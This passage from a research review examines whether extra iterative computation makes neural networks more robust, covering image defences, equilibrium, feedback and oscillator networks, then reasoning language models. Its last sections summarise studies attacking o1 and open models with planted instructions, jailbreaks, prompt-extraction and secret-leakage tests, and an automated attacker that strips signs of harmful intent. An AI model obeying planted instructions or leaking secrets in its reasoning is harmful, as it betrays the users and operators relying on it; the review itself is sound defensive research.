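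The anti-adversary is the clearest example of a defence that obstructs attacks without adding robustness. It alters the image to make the static model more confident in the class it already predicts. Apart from rare numerical errors, the predicted class never changes. The high confidence flattens the loss, so gradients and confidence scores give attacks little information. An attack that used only the predicted class left both the defended and the static model at 66.6% accuracy. Perturbations made for the static model lowered both to 63.7%.

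Self-supervised purification alters an image until the network's outputs for two modified copies of it are similar. When Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over the intermediate images, accuracy dropped to 3.7%. For score-based purification, which adds noise to an image and then removes it in ten steps, they averaged over 200 random runs. They left both loops unchanged and designed the attacks to account for them.

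AID-purifier seemed to help on photographs of house numbers, raising robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, or to 25.0% under a longer attack. But the static model was unusually weak on these images. Croce and colleagues reached more than 40% with ordinary adversarial training alone.

### Equilibrium networks under suitable attacks

Most of these defences add a loop to a classifier that has already been trained, but in an equilibrium network the loop is the classifier. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, Yang, Pang and Liu (2022) trained such networks on adversarial CIFAR-10 images with perturbations bounded by 8/255.

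One of their networks closely resembles the example in which the implicit derivative points the wrong way. Its solver stopped after eight steps, when the state was still far from a fixed point. The network classified 78.2% of clean images correctly and 80.0% under a standard attack that used the implicit derivative. Accuracy fell to 37.1% when the attack used gradients computed through a few unrolled steps, and to 5.95% under an attack that used no gradients. Running the original attack for 1,000 steps instead of ten made no difference because the extra steps used the same faulty gradient.

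Another problem was that, in networks that did reach a fixed point, early states appeared more robust than final ones. This might suggest that when an equilibrium network is under attack, its output should be taken from an early state. In a network trained with 50 solver steps, an early state scored 75% under the standard attack and the final state scored 38%.

The standard attack takes its gradient only at the fixed point, not at the states the solver passes through. The resulting perturbations target the final state and may have little effect on an earlier one. Yang and colleagues developed two ways to estimate gradients at the intermediate states. Under attacks that used these estimates, the early state's accuracy fell from 75% to 12%.

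Perturbations aimed at the early state left the final state with about 70% accuracy. This suggested averaging the states from all steps as another defence, so that an attacker has to disturb the whole run. In a network with eight solver steps, the averaged state had 47.1% accuracy under the strongest attack that Yang and colleagues tried against it, compared with 37.3% for the final state and 25.4% for the early state under the strongest attacks against each. Averaging is the most promising use of repeated steps in their experiments. However, their gradients for intermediate states were approximate, so a better attack on the average might reduce its advantage.

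They compared the averaged networks with adversarially trained single-pass networks that have about the same number of parameters. The table shows accuracy in percent. For the equilibrium networks, it lists the lowest accuracy across all the attack variants they ran.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 10-step gradient attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10M | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
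| Equilibrium, large | 10M | 79.67 | 47.12 | 48.37 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 48M | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| Equilibrium, extra large | 48M | 81.17 | 51.70 | 54.09 |

A network's robust accuracy can be no higher than its lowest score under any attack. By that measure, the single-pass networks lead the equilibrium networks by 1.4 points at the smaller size and 0.5 points at the larger, and they also classify more clean images correctly. Yang and colleagues describe the equilibrium networks as competitive, or even slightly better, because the larger one leads under AutoAttack. But AutoAttack was weaker than the ten-step attack against the equilibrium networks, the reverse of the usual order. This suggests that AutoAttack doesn't suit these networks well and that their true robust accuracy may be lower than measured.

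The benefit of adversarial training was far larger than any of these differences. An equilibrium network trained only on clean images classified 92.5% of them correctly and scored 0% under the standard attack. Settling to a fixed point gave it no measurable protection. (The certified equilibrium networks described earlier add explicit limits on sensitivity.)

In a follow-up, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the earlier equilibrium networks were less robust than comparable single-pass ones. They noticed that the network settled about as well on attacked images as on clean ones, but its predictions tended to be less certain. Their method alters the input at intervals while the solver runs, within a bound, to make the prediction more certain.

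This raised the worst-case score from 47.58% to 49.31%, compared with 48.51% for ResNet-18, but accuracy on clean images was five points lower than ResNet-18's. The method is a form of purification, so its 0.8-point lead depends on how well the attacks account for the changing input. The anti-adversary also made predictions more certain, but it provided no real protection.

### The evaluation checklist

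Carlini and colleagues published general advice on testing defences in 2019. Croce and colleagues add six recommendations for defences that adapt at inference:

1. Attack the static model and give the altered images to the full defence, including images that raise the loss without causing an error.
2. Use several black-box attacks to check that the defence is more robust than its static model.
3. Attack the full defence with strong white-box methods wherever possible.
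4. If its gradients vanish or don't exist, try several approximations, including some that use the intermediate steps.
5. If the defence is random, average over many runs or fix the random numbers.
6. Design an attack for the particular defence, and check that it does better than the general ones.

They also ask researchers to weigh any gain in robustness against the extra computation. Some of the screening can be automated. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that looks for signs of masked gradients before a full test, for instance by comparing white-box with black-box results. Such a tool can give reason for suspicion, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable to an untried attack.

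### What an iterative defence has to beat

The best static classifier on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 93.68% accuracy on clean images. It is a large single-pass network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues designed it by measuring how robustness grows with model size and the amount and quality of training data, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024).

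MeanSparse has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%. It adds to the same network an operation that suppresses small variations in the network's features. An attack suited to this operation lowers the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) still uses the 75.28% figure and calls MeanSparse the most robust model. The newest of the 98 models in his survey of this RobustBench category date from 2024, so the leaderboard may not include the latest work.

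A small iterative network can be interesting without beating a giant one, but training data still matter. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 58.50% for PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, trained with 100 million synthetic images. That is about ten points higher than the ResNet-18 in the comparison with equilibrium networks. In those experiments, no change to the solver gave an equilibrium network nearly as large an advantage in robustness over a matched single-pass network.

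Perfect robust accuracy isn't a realistic target. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% as training scales up. From a small test, they estimated a similar limit for people viewing perturbed images, because some perturbations within the bound change what the image appears to show.

Since 2022, researchers have paid much attention to purification with diffusion models, networks trained to turn noise into images over many small steps. The defence adds noise to an image, which should drown out the perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise before classification. The original paper on DiffPure, a well-known version, reported 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a later test by other researchers gave 51.13%. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% on 512 images under an attack that accounts more fully for the many steps and the randomness.

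Newer purifiers have higher reported scores, but these often come from older tests. For example, *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) claims the best robustness of any purifier, using the evaluation procedure that had given DiffPure 51.13%. A stronger attack later lowered DiffPure's score by more than five points, so the newer result may also be too high. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness in these tests.

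One published figure, 75.67%, is above the static record of 73.71%. It comes from HyperAI's online results table *Adversarial Defense On Cifar 10* and is for a classifier built from a diffusion model. The table omits the attack used, so the figure doesn't establish that the classifier withstands an adaptive attack. DiffPure and the nine inference-time defences that Croce and colleagues tested have published results under attacks suited to them, and all are more than seven points below the static record.

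### The case for continuing

Croce and colleagues call their results disappointing, but still think such defences could bring significant gains. A defence that can change its input or its own parameters has options that a static model lacks, and similar methods have improved accuracy on common corruptions. The results refute the claims made for nine particular defences, but a better procedure may exist.

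They also suggest that the heavy computation these defences require could become an advantage if each extra computation by the defender forces even more on the attacker. Their attack on score-based purification took ten steps with 200 random runs each, so it ran the defence about 2,000 times for every image. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of attacks on purification, reports one attack on a diffusion purifier that took about 2,000 GPU hours. A second attack succeeded with only two processors running for two days.

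The expense of an attack may deter someone with little money, but it doesn't make the network's answers more stable. It also discourages researchers from testing a defence thoroughly, so a defence that is expensive to test can keep an inflated score for longer than one that is cheap to test.

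## Feedback and oscillator networks against adversarial images

Several research groups have built networks around forms of recurrence taken from theories of the brain and reported that these networks resist adversarial images. CNN-F and Predify use top-down connections to reconstruct the activity of earlier layers. Kuramoto networks treat neurons as oscillators that pull each other into alignment. These results support premise 5, that an attacker can't steer the extra steps as easily as a single pass, only if the attacks used to test the networks properly accounted for the recurrence.

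### CNN-F: agreement between features and label

In Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, the loop looks for an interpretation of the image whose parts agree with each other. The parts are the image features $h$, the label $y$ and a set of switches $z$, which record the units that were active and the positions that supplied the largest value in each small region. A generative model gives the joint probability of all three. The network aims for a state in which each part is the most probable one given the other two:

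$$\hat y = \arg\max_y p(y \mid \hat h, \hat z), \qquad \hat h = \arg\max_h p(h \mid \hat y, \hat z), \qquad \hat z = \arg\max_z p(z \mid \hat h, \hat y).$$

It approaches such a state as follows:

1. The first few layers turn the image into features $h_0$.
2. The remaining layers compute label scores and switches from those features.
3. The feedback path runs the same weights in reverse and generates the features $g$ that would fit these scores and switches.
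4. The features move part of the way towards the generated ones, $h_{t+1} = h_t + \eta\,(g_{t+1} - h_t)$.
5. The remaining layers run again from the new features, with some feedback mixed into each layer, and the cycle repeats.

The image enters only through $h_0$, so CNN-F has no input injection. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, $\eta$ was 0.1 and the network ran for two iterations. The original features therefore still had a weight of $0.9^2$, or 81%, at the end.

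Huang and colleagues cite the experiment on time-limited human vision as a reason to expect feedback to make networks more robust. They first trained small networks on clean images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Networks trained with more iterations were more accurate under attack. A network trained with five iterations also corrected some of its wrong answers from one iteration to the next, and it improved more when the perturbations were stronger.

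But the attack used to produce these results targeted the output of the first pass. Accuracy can then rise over later iterations simply because the attack didn't target them, as happened in Yang and colleagues' equilibrium networks.

Huang and colleagues also attacked the whole loop and found this less effective than attacking the first pass. They say this is because the attack had to approximate derivatives for the network's switching operations, which have no useful derivative, and had to backpropagate through a network several times deeper. Both the approximation and the added depth can cause gradient masking.

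One experiment on CIFAR-10 compared CNN-F with a single-pass network, both adversarially trained. The bound was 8/255, and the table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs. The SPSA attack estimates the gradient from the loss on randomly altered images, so it doesn't need derivatives from the network.

| Attack | Single-pass network | CNN-F, last iteration | CNN-F, average of iterations |
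|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.09 | 78.68 | 80.27 |
| Gradient attack on the first pass | 42.31 | 48.90 | 48.72 |
| Gradient attack on the whole loop | 42.31 | 49.35 | 55.02 |
| SPSA on the first pass | 66.61 | 68.75 | 71.56 |
| SPSA on the whole loop | 66.61 | 51.46 | 58.83 |
| Perturbations made for the single-pass network | – | 66.19 | 67.09 |

Judged by the lowest score in each column, CNN-F leads by about 6.5 points, but the SPSA results make this lead doubtful. The gradient attack lowers accuracy by 24 points more than SPSA on the single-pass network, but by only two to four points more when the target is the whole loop of CNN-F. The gradient through the loop was probably poor, as one would expect from the approximated derivatives. If a better gradient attack on the loop beat SPSA by even half of that 24-point gap, the last iteration of CNN-F would score below 40%, less than the single-pass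 network.

When an SPSA attack targets the whole feedback loop, CNN-F scores 8 to 15 points below the single-pass network, because the loop gives the attacker something extra to exploit.

The choice of layer for the reconstruction also affected how misleading the whole-loop attack was. In a version that reconstructed an earlier layer, the averaged answer kept 67.4% accuracy when the gradient attack targeted the whole loop but only 45.6% when it targeted the first pass. The whole-loop attack uses more of the network, so it should not have been 22 points less effective. Huang and colleagues suggest that a designer might still prefer high accuracy under the whole-loop attack if attackers can't read the intermediate outputs, but a white-box attacker can read them.

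The training methods also differed. CNN-F learned from both clean and adversarial images, and an additional loss pushed the features it generated for an adversarial image towards those for the clean one. Some of its advantage under the first-pass attack could come from this training. On Fashion-MNIST, where the adversarially trained CNN-F ran for one iteration, its worst score was only 1.3 to 2.5 points above the single-pass network's.

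### Predify: predictive coding on a finished network

Predictive coding is a theory of the brain in which each level of a hierarchy predicts the activity of the level below and uses the error to correct itself. Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, added this process to two single-pass networks that others had already trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. Let $e_n$ be the activity of layer $n$, with the image as $e_0$, and let $d_n$ be the prediction of $e_n$ that comes from the layer above. After an ordinary first pass, each layer updates by

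$$e_n \leftarrow \beta F_n + \lambda d_n + (1-\beta-\lambda)\,e_n - \alpha G_n.$$

The coefficients can differ between layers. The terms do the following:

- $\beta F_n$ is the feedforward term. $F_n$ is what the original network's weights compute from the layer below, which has just been through its own update. At the lowest level they receive the unchanged image, so the network has input injection.
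- $\lambda d_n$ is the feedback term, which pulls the layer towards what the layer above predicts.
- $(1-\beta-\lambda)\,e_n$ is the memory term, which keeps part of the layer's previous activity.
- $\alpha G_n$ is the error-correction term. $G_n$ is the gradient, with respect to $e_n$, of the mean squared difference between the layer below and its prediction $d_{n-1}$. Subtracting it changes $e_n$ in the direction that makes this prediction more accurate.

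The default settings were $\beta = 0.8$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. Suppose a unit's activity is 2, the layer below drives it towards 3, the layer above predicts 1 and the error gradient is 5. Its new activity is $0.8 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 - 0.01 \times 5 = 2.65$, most of which comes from the feedforward term, $0.8 \times 3$. The original predictive coding model of the 1990s had no such term, and errors carried most of the information upwards. Choksi and colleagues found that adding the term made training more stable.

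They froze the original weights and trained only the feedback connections, to reconstruct each layer's activity on clean images after a single pass. The network is therefore identical to the original classifier before the first update, which is a better control than most papers on recurrent vision have. In the notation used earlier for corrupted images, $A_1 = A_0$ by construction, so any gain must come from the extra steps and the settings that control them.

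On ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise, both networks became more accurate over successive steps, though they lost a little accuracy on clean images. The activity in every layer also moved closer to what the clean photograph would produce. Nobody had trained the feedback connections to remove noise. They probably do so because they were trained to reproduce clean images and reproduce noise badly, so their predictions leave much of it out.

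For noisy photographs, this is direct evidence for premise 3, that extra steps move the state towards the right answer. But with the default settings, the gains on ImageNet-C were limited to several kinds of additive noise. The mean corruption error over 19 corruption types fell only after Choksi and colleagues tuned the coefficients. With tuning, the extra steps also helped a version of EfficientNetB0 that was already robust to corruptions.

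A later study with overlapping authorship, *On the role of feedback in visual processing* by Alamia and colleagues (2021), used Predify to examine when feedback helps. According to Choksi and colleagues' summary, feedback always made residual networks more robust to noise when the experimenters could tune the feedforward, feedback and memory coefficients separately for each noise type, but it was difficult to find a single set that worked for all types. This is a serious restriction because the type of noise is usually unknown when a network is in use. Greco and colleagues' controlled comparison also found that the benefit of top-down feedback depended on training with dropout.

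For the adversarial tests, Choksi and colleagues selected 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly at every step. Each targeted attack was designed to make the network choose a particular wrong class, which stayed the same for every number of steps. On average, the attacks succeeded less often as the number of steps increased, although the trend reversed for a few perturbation sizes. The researchers report success rates relative to the original network. They describe both networks as still far from the best adversarial defences, which they attribute to their decision not to use adversarial training or tune the coefficients for each attack.

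The lower success rate at later steps could come from gradient masking, since each step makes the unrolled network deeper. In one check, Choksi and colleagues avoided this problem by using HopSkipJump, an attack that relies only on the network's decisions, not its gradients. They ran it on 100 images and only on the EfficientNet version. Decision-based attacks need many queries to find small perturbations, so the result supports the claim but doesn't settle it.

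The update equation also gives a reason for caution, because its lowest-level error-correction term compares the network's reconstruction with the image it received, which under attack is the altered image. The correction therefore pushes the reconstruction toward the attacker's perturbation as well as the photograph. This does little harm if the feedback connections can't reproduce the perturbation, as seems to be the case with random noise. But an attacker who knows the feedback weights could look for a perturbation that those connections reproduce well.

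### Kuramoto networks: neurons as oscillators

The Kuramoto model is a description from physics of how oscillators fall into step, as fireflies do when they flash together. Each oscillator has an angle $\theta_i$, which changes according to

$$\dot\theta_i = \omega_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i).$$

The number $\omega_i$ is the oscillator's own speed. When the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive, oscillator $i$ turns towards oscillator $j$, and when it is negative, it turns towards the opposite direction. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, built networks, called AKOrN, from a generalised version. Each neuron is an arrow $x_i$ of length 1 in $N$ dimensions, and a layer repeats the update

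$$\Delta x_i = \Omega_i x_i + \mathrm{Proj}_{x_i}\Big(c_i + \sum_j J_{ij} x_j\Big), \qquad x_i \leftarrow \frac{x_i + \gamma\,\Delta x_i}{\|x_i + \gamma\,\Delta x_i\|}.$$

The matrix $\Omega_i$ rotates the arrow. The term $c_i$ comes from the image or the previous layer and stays the same at every step, so it acts as input injection. The sum is the pull from other oscillators. The projection, $\mathrm{Proj}_{x}(y) = y - \langle y, x\rangle x$, removes the part of the pull that points along the arrow, and the division restores the arrow's length to 1. At the end of each layer, the network reads out the lengths of weighted sums of arrows. These lengths depend on the arrows' relative directions and would not change if all the arrows turned together.

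The networks started from random arrows, so the attack was a version of AutoAttack that averages the gradient over several random runs. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, with an attack bound of 8/255. None of these networks was trained on adversarial images.

| Network | Clean | Under attack | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.41 | 0.00 | 81.5 |
| ResNet trained with strong Gaussian noise | 83.9 | 25.5 | 73.6 |
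| Oscillators, convolutional | 88.91 | 58.91 | 83.0 |
| Oscillators, convolution and attention | 91.23 | 51.56 | 86.4 |
| Oscillators with $N = 2$ | 84.6 | 64.9 | 78.3 |
| The same without the projection | 89.9 | 0.1 | 82.4 |

A score of 64.9% without adversarial training would be remarkable if it held under stronger attacks. Lower clean accuracy alone doesn't explain the score, since the noise-trained ResNet lost as much clean accuracy and reached 25.5%.

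Miyato and colleagues attribute the robustness to strong regularisation, meaning that the oscillators restrict which functions the network can learn. With $N = 2$, each neuron is an arrow on a circle, and the restriction is so strong that the network can hardly learn some other tasks. In their sudoku experiments, networks with $N = 4$ solved every ordinary test puzzle and about 52% of the harder ones, while networks with $N = 2$ solved almost none of either. Running the $N = 4$ version for more steps than in training raised its score on the harder puzzles from 17% to 52%, so extra steps help this kind of network to reason. However, the version that resists attacks on images is the one with $N = 2$.

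### What the projection does

The last two rows of the table show that synchronisation alone can't explain the robustness. Without the projection, oscillators still pull each other into alignment and accuracy on clean and corrupted images rises, but robust accuracy falls from 64.9% to 0.1%.

A small calculation shows one thing that the projection changes. Take a single arrow, ignore its own rotation, and let a pull of fixed direction and strength $\kappa$ act on it, with $\gamma = 1$. If the arrow is at an angle $\theta$ from the pull, one update with the projection gives

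$$\theta' = \theta - \arctan(\kappa\sin\theta) \approx (1-\kappa)\,\theta \quad \text{for small } \theta.$$

Without the projection, the angle after one update is approximately $\theta/(1+\kappa)$. For $\kappa = 3$ and a starting angle of 5°, this update moves the arrow to about 1° from the pull, and later updates keep bringing it closer. With the projection, the arrow overshoots to about 10° on the other side, then to about 17° on the original side. Whenever $\kappa$ is greater than 2, the projected update drives a nearly aligned arrow away from alignment.

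If trained networks work in this range, a tiny change in the image could change the arrows erratically from one step to the next. The gradient would then poorly predict the loss a short distance away, and gradient attacks would fail for a reason unrelated to robustness. The readout combines many arrows, so the network could still classify well by averaging out much of the fluctuation. Miyato and colleagues show that the arrows stay noisy between consecutive steps when $N = 2$, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. A direct test would measure how quickly nearby states move apart in a trained network, as Viakhirev and colleagues did for puzzle solvers.

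### Oscillators with predictive pretraining

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report a much higher score for the same kind of network. Their method, Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL), trains an oscillator network in two stages. The network first learns, without labels, to predict its internal representation of one altered view of an image from its representation of another. It then learns to classify images using labels. The network has three layers of oscillators with $N = 2$, and each layer runs for three steps.

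On CIFAR-10, OPL reached 76.63% robust accuracy at 8/255, averaged over five trained networks, and 50.44% on CIFAR-100. Training it took 358 times less computation than training Bartoldson and colleagues' single-pass network, which scores 73.71% on RobustBench. Habibi and colleagues say the accuracies aren't directly comparable because they used the random version of AutoAttack, not the standard one. The random version consists of two gradient attacks and omits the standard version's black-box attack.

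In their ablation, most of the robustness came from the oscillators. A ResNet-50 had 0.31% robust accuracy without the predictive pretraining and 0.17% with it. The oscillator network had 64.98% without it, and pretraining seemed to add almost 12 points. They ran several more attacks on CIFAR-10, all with the same bound.

| Attack | Oscillators alone | OPL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.99 | 86.81 |
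| Square Attack (black-box) | – | 81.81 |
| Gradient attack, 10 steps | – | 79.80 |
| Gradient attack, 100 steps | – | 76.10 |
| AutoAttack, random version | 64.98 | 76.63 |
| Perturbations made for a ResNet-50 | 67.05 | 70.59 |

Habibi and colleagues find it reassuring that more attack steps lower the accuracy and that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, does worse than the white-box attacks. But in the last row, perturbations made for an unrelated ResNet-50 fooled OPL more often than perturbations made with full knowledge of OPL, so the white-box attacks must have missed many perturbations within the bound. OPL's robust accuracy is therefore at most 70.59%, which is below the single-pass record. Counting an image as robust only if it withstands both attacks would probably lower the figure further. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may also reduce it.

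The transfer attack also changes the estimate of how much pretraining helps, because a real gain in robustness should appear under that attack too. OPL leads the plain oscillator network by 11.7 points under the white-box attack but by only 3.5 under the transfer attack. The plain network had similar room to improve in both tests, at 20 and 18 points below its clean accuracy. OPL was also already 1.8 points better on clean images. Most of the apparent benefit of pretraining could therefore be masking, with a small real gain.

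The plain oscillator network doesn't have this particular problem, because the white-box attack did more damage to it than the transfer attack did. Its score of about 65% is still an upper bound on its robustness. Habibi and colleagues compare OPL with DiffPure's original score under the random version of AutoAttack. Later testers lowered that score by 20 points, so the same attack could be overestimating the robustness of oscillator networks.

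A network trained with five steps per layer scored 65.36% on clean images and 54.05% under attack, well below the three-step network on both. This suggests that robustness doesn't increase with the number of steps. However, Habibi and colleagues trained the two networks separately, so the comparison doesn't show what extra steps would do in a single trained network.

Robustness depends much more on the number of dimensions. With $N = 4$ and otherwise the same settings, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues conjecture that arrows on a circle have to agree so closely that individual features can't follow the attacker's perturbation, while four dimensions allow a perturbation that doesn't disturb the agreement. They offer no theory that predicts which settings are robust. The overshooting calculation holds in any number of dimensions, so it could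 explain the difference only if networks with $N = 4$ learn weaker pulls.

Pretraining modestly improved accuracy on common corruptions, which involve no attacker and so can't be affected by masking. OPL averaged 82.61% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 80.69% for the plain oscillator network, and did better on all 15 corruption types. Kireev and colleagues' single-pass network, trained with Gaussian noise, reached 85.0% on the same benchmark.

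### Results that other groups have checked

The groups that designed CNN-F, Predify and OPL produced the adversarial scores reported above for those networks. A second group has partly checked the oscillator network's score. Habibi and colleagues measured 64.98%, and its inventors, Miyato and colleagues, measured 64.9%. This agreement suggests that others can reproduce the training and the measurement. But both groups used a randomised version of AutoAttack, so both would miss any weakness that it fails to detect, and Habibi and colleagues were trying to extend the design, not break it.

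Choksi and colleagues critically re-examined a predictive coding network that Wen and colleagues published in 2018. Its reported advantage was in accuracy on clean images, which was more than 70% after six cycles of feedback, compared with about 60% for the single-pass baseline. Using the original code, Choksi and colleagues raised the baseline to 70% with small changes to its learning rate. Adding a normalisation layer raised it to an average of 72%, level with the recurrent network, which did not benefit from the same addition.

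They also found that the apparent improvement from cycle to cycle came from seven separate networks, each trained and tested at a different number of cycles. A single trained network performed at chance in the early cycles and became accurate only in the last few. Its total reconstruction error, which predictive coding is supposed to reduce, grew exponentially as it ran.

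## Language models that reason longer or loop internally

A reasoning language model writes out intermediate steps, often thousands of words of them, before it gives a final answer. It produces one token at a time and computes each from the prompt and everything it has written so far. If $x$ is the prompt and $s(t)$ is the text after $t$ tokens, then

$$s(t+1) = \big(s(t),\ \text{a token drawn from } N(x, s(t))\big).$$

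This makes written reasoning an iterative computation, with the prompt available at every step, as in a network with input injection. But each step only adds to the state, so a mistake stays in the text and the model can override it only by writing a correction later.

The state also consists of words, so people can read it, and the model can restate an instruction from the prompt and check a planned answer against it. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o1 family of models. The prompt contained a section with 22 worked problems that all had the answer 42, and an instruction to ignore that section. In its reasoning, the model considered answering 42, restated the instruction, multiplied 66 by 53 and gave the correct answer, 3,498. A model might do an equivalent check in a hidden state, but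 nobody could read it directly.

### OpenAI's tests of o1-preview and o1-mini

The claim that longer reasoning makes language models harder to attack dates from a January 2025 OpenAI study by Zaremba and colleagues. They varied the reasoning effort of o1-preview and o1-mini without training either model against the attacks. Because the parameters were the same at every effort level, this comparison isolates the effect of extra steps better than most comparisons on corrupted images do.

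In the main tasks, the model had to solve a math problem while the attacker controlled a block of text it was supposed to ignore. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In other tasks, the model had to answer questions from a web page with planted instructions, follow a clear rule, refuse harmful requests, or classify altered images. The attacks included long series of misleading examples and an automated attacker that revised its approach after each failure, up to 25 times.

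On the mathematical tasks, adding misleading examples made the attack more successful. But for any fixed number of examples, the success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned longer. The planted web instructions also stopped working in most settings. In another test, the researchers combined 60 harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's refusals). They scored only the worst tenth of the responses to each request, and this score improved almost steadily with more reasoning.

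Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules, without knowing which effort level the model was using. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, then tested each prompt at the other levels.

| Requested effort | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

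Breaking the model took about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, although the three middle levels hardly differed. People still broke the model at every level, so the highest level made attacks harder but did not prevent them.

The most direct test of premise 5, that an attacker can't steer the extra steps as easily as a single pass, was a white-box attack that used gradients to optimise the vectors representing tokens in the attacker's block. More reasoning helped the model on nearly all tasks, but attacks using several of these vectors with no limit on their size succeeded almost every time. Limiting the vectors to a normal size weakened the attack, though Zaremba and colleagues are less confident that this version can't be strengthened.

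The attack may also have been weaker than it could be because it relied on a chain of reasoning sampled in advance. Drawing a word has no useful derivative, so the researchers sampled the chain first, then optimised the vectors to make that chain, followed by the wrong answer, more probable. An attacker who also searched for a chain better suited to the attack might do better.

### Where extra reasoning did not help

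As computation increased, attack success sometimes rose at first before falling towards zero. The initial rise occurred because a model needs some reasoning to solve the problem and follow the misleading pattern of answering with seven times the correct result.

A more important exception was harmful requests where it is unclear whether the model should comply. The automated attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every effort level, usually by removing signs of harmful intent. For example, it may be acceptable to answer a question about how people plagiarised in the past, even if it is not acceptable to help someone plagiarise. Zaremba and colleagues therefore attribute these failures to a mismatch between the grader and OpenAI's rules rather than to a lack of robustness. That is plausible for their examples, but deployed models routinely have to apply rules with unclear boundaries,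 so the exception covers much of what people want from a robust model.

An attacker can also try to shorten a model's reasoning, the reverse of a slowdown attack on an early-exit network. The shortening attack worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. The model's owner could at least watch for unusually short reasoning.

At every effort level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in cases with a median amount. Zaremba and colleagues think the model was stuck in unproductive loops in those cases. Another possibility is that harder cases cause both longer reasoning and more errors. More effort therefore helps on average across many inputs, but a long chain of reasoning on one input doesn't mean the answer is more reliable.

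### Longer reasoning in open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment with 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model reached its budget, they ended the reasoning and asked for the final answer. If it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" so that it would continue.

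Longer reasoning helped the models ignore instructions planted in a document. QwQ-32B did so about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and 75% with 16,000. The same increase raised its success at keeping a secret in its prompt from about 60% to 80%. But longer reasoning made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them regardless of how many tokens it was given.

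Wu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to explicit instructions in their prompts, such as an order not to follow anything in the document, which the models could identify and apply when given more tokens. The size of the gains also depends on the starting point, because stopping after 100 tokens interrupts a model that normally reasons for much longer. Part of the improvement may therefore come from letting it finish.

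### When an attacker can read the reasoning

These scores count only the final answer. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning itself contained the secret, the planted instruction or harmful content. By this measure, robustness fell as reasoning grew longer. R1-Qwen-14B's score on planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%, and its score for keeping secrets fell by roughly 60%. Scores on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

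A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that each new token has at least probability $p$ of revealing something forbidden, whatever the model has written before. The probability of at least one such token in a chain of length $L$ is then

$$P(L) \ge 1-(1-p)^L.$$

With $p = 0.0001$, the bound is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

This measure can hardly improve with length, because anything forbidden in the first 100 tokens is still there after 16,000. It may also count as a failure a model that mentions a planted instruction only to reject it, as o1 did with the answer 42. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the decline matters little for planted instructions, since the attacker wants to change the final output. But if someone can read the reasoning and it contains a secret or dangerous advice, a correct refusal in the final output comes too late to prevent the disclosure.

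Hiding the reasoning offers only partial protection. In a public competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Some models can also use outside tools while they reason, so an intermediate step can do damage that the final answer doesn't undo. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting models write tool requests in their reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning made no unsafe requests with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens, but its safety score fell to about 87% with a budget of 8,000 tokens.

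### Refusals that change little during reasoning

The flat results on harmful requests may be due to ambiguity, or to refusal being largely determined before the models write any reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested the second explanation on four open reasoning models, using 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts for the main comparisons. A simple classifier given only the hidden state at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95.

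They also cut the reasoning short at various points and sampled eight final answers from each. If a share $q$ of the answers are refusals, then $4q(1-q)$ measures how much the answers disagree, from 0 for full agreement to 1 for an even split. After only 20% of the reasoning, the average disagreement was below 0.2 in every model. The value is 0.19 when 5% of answers differ from the rest.

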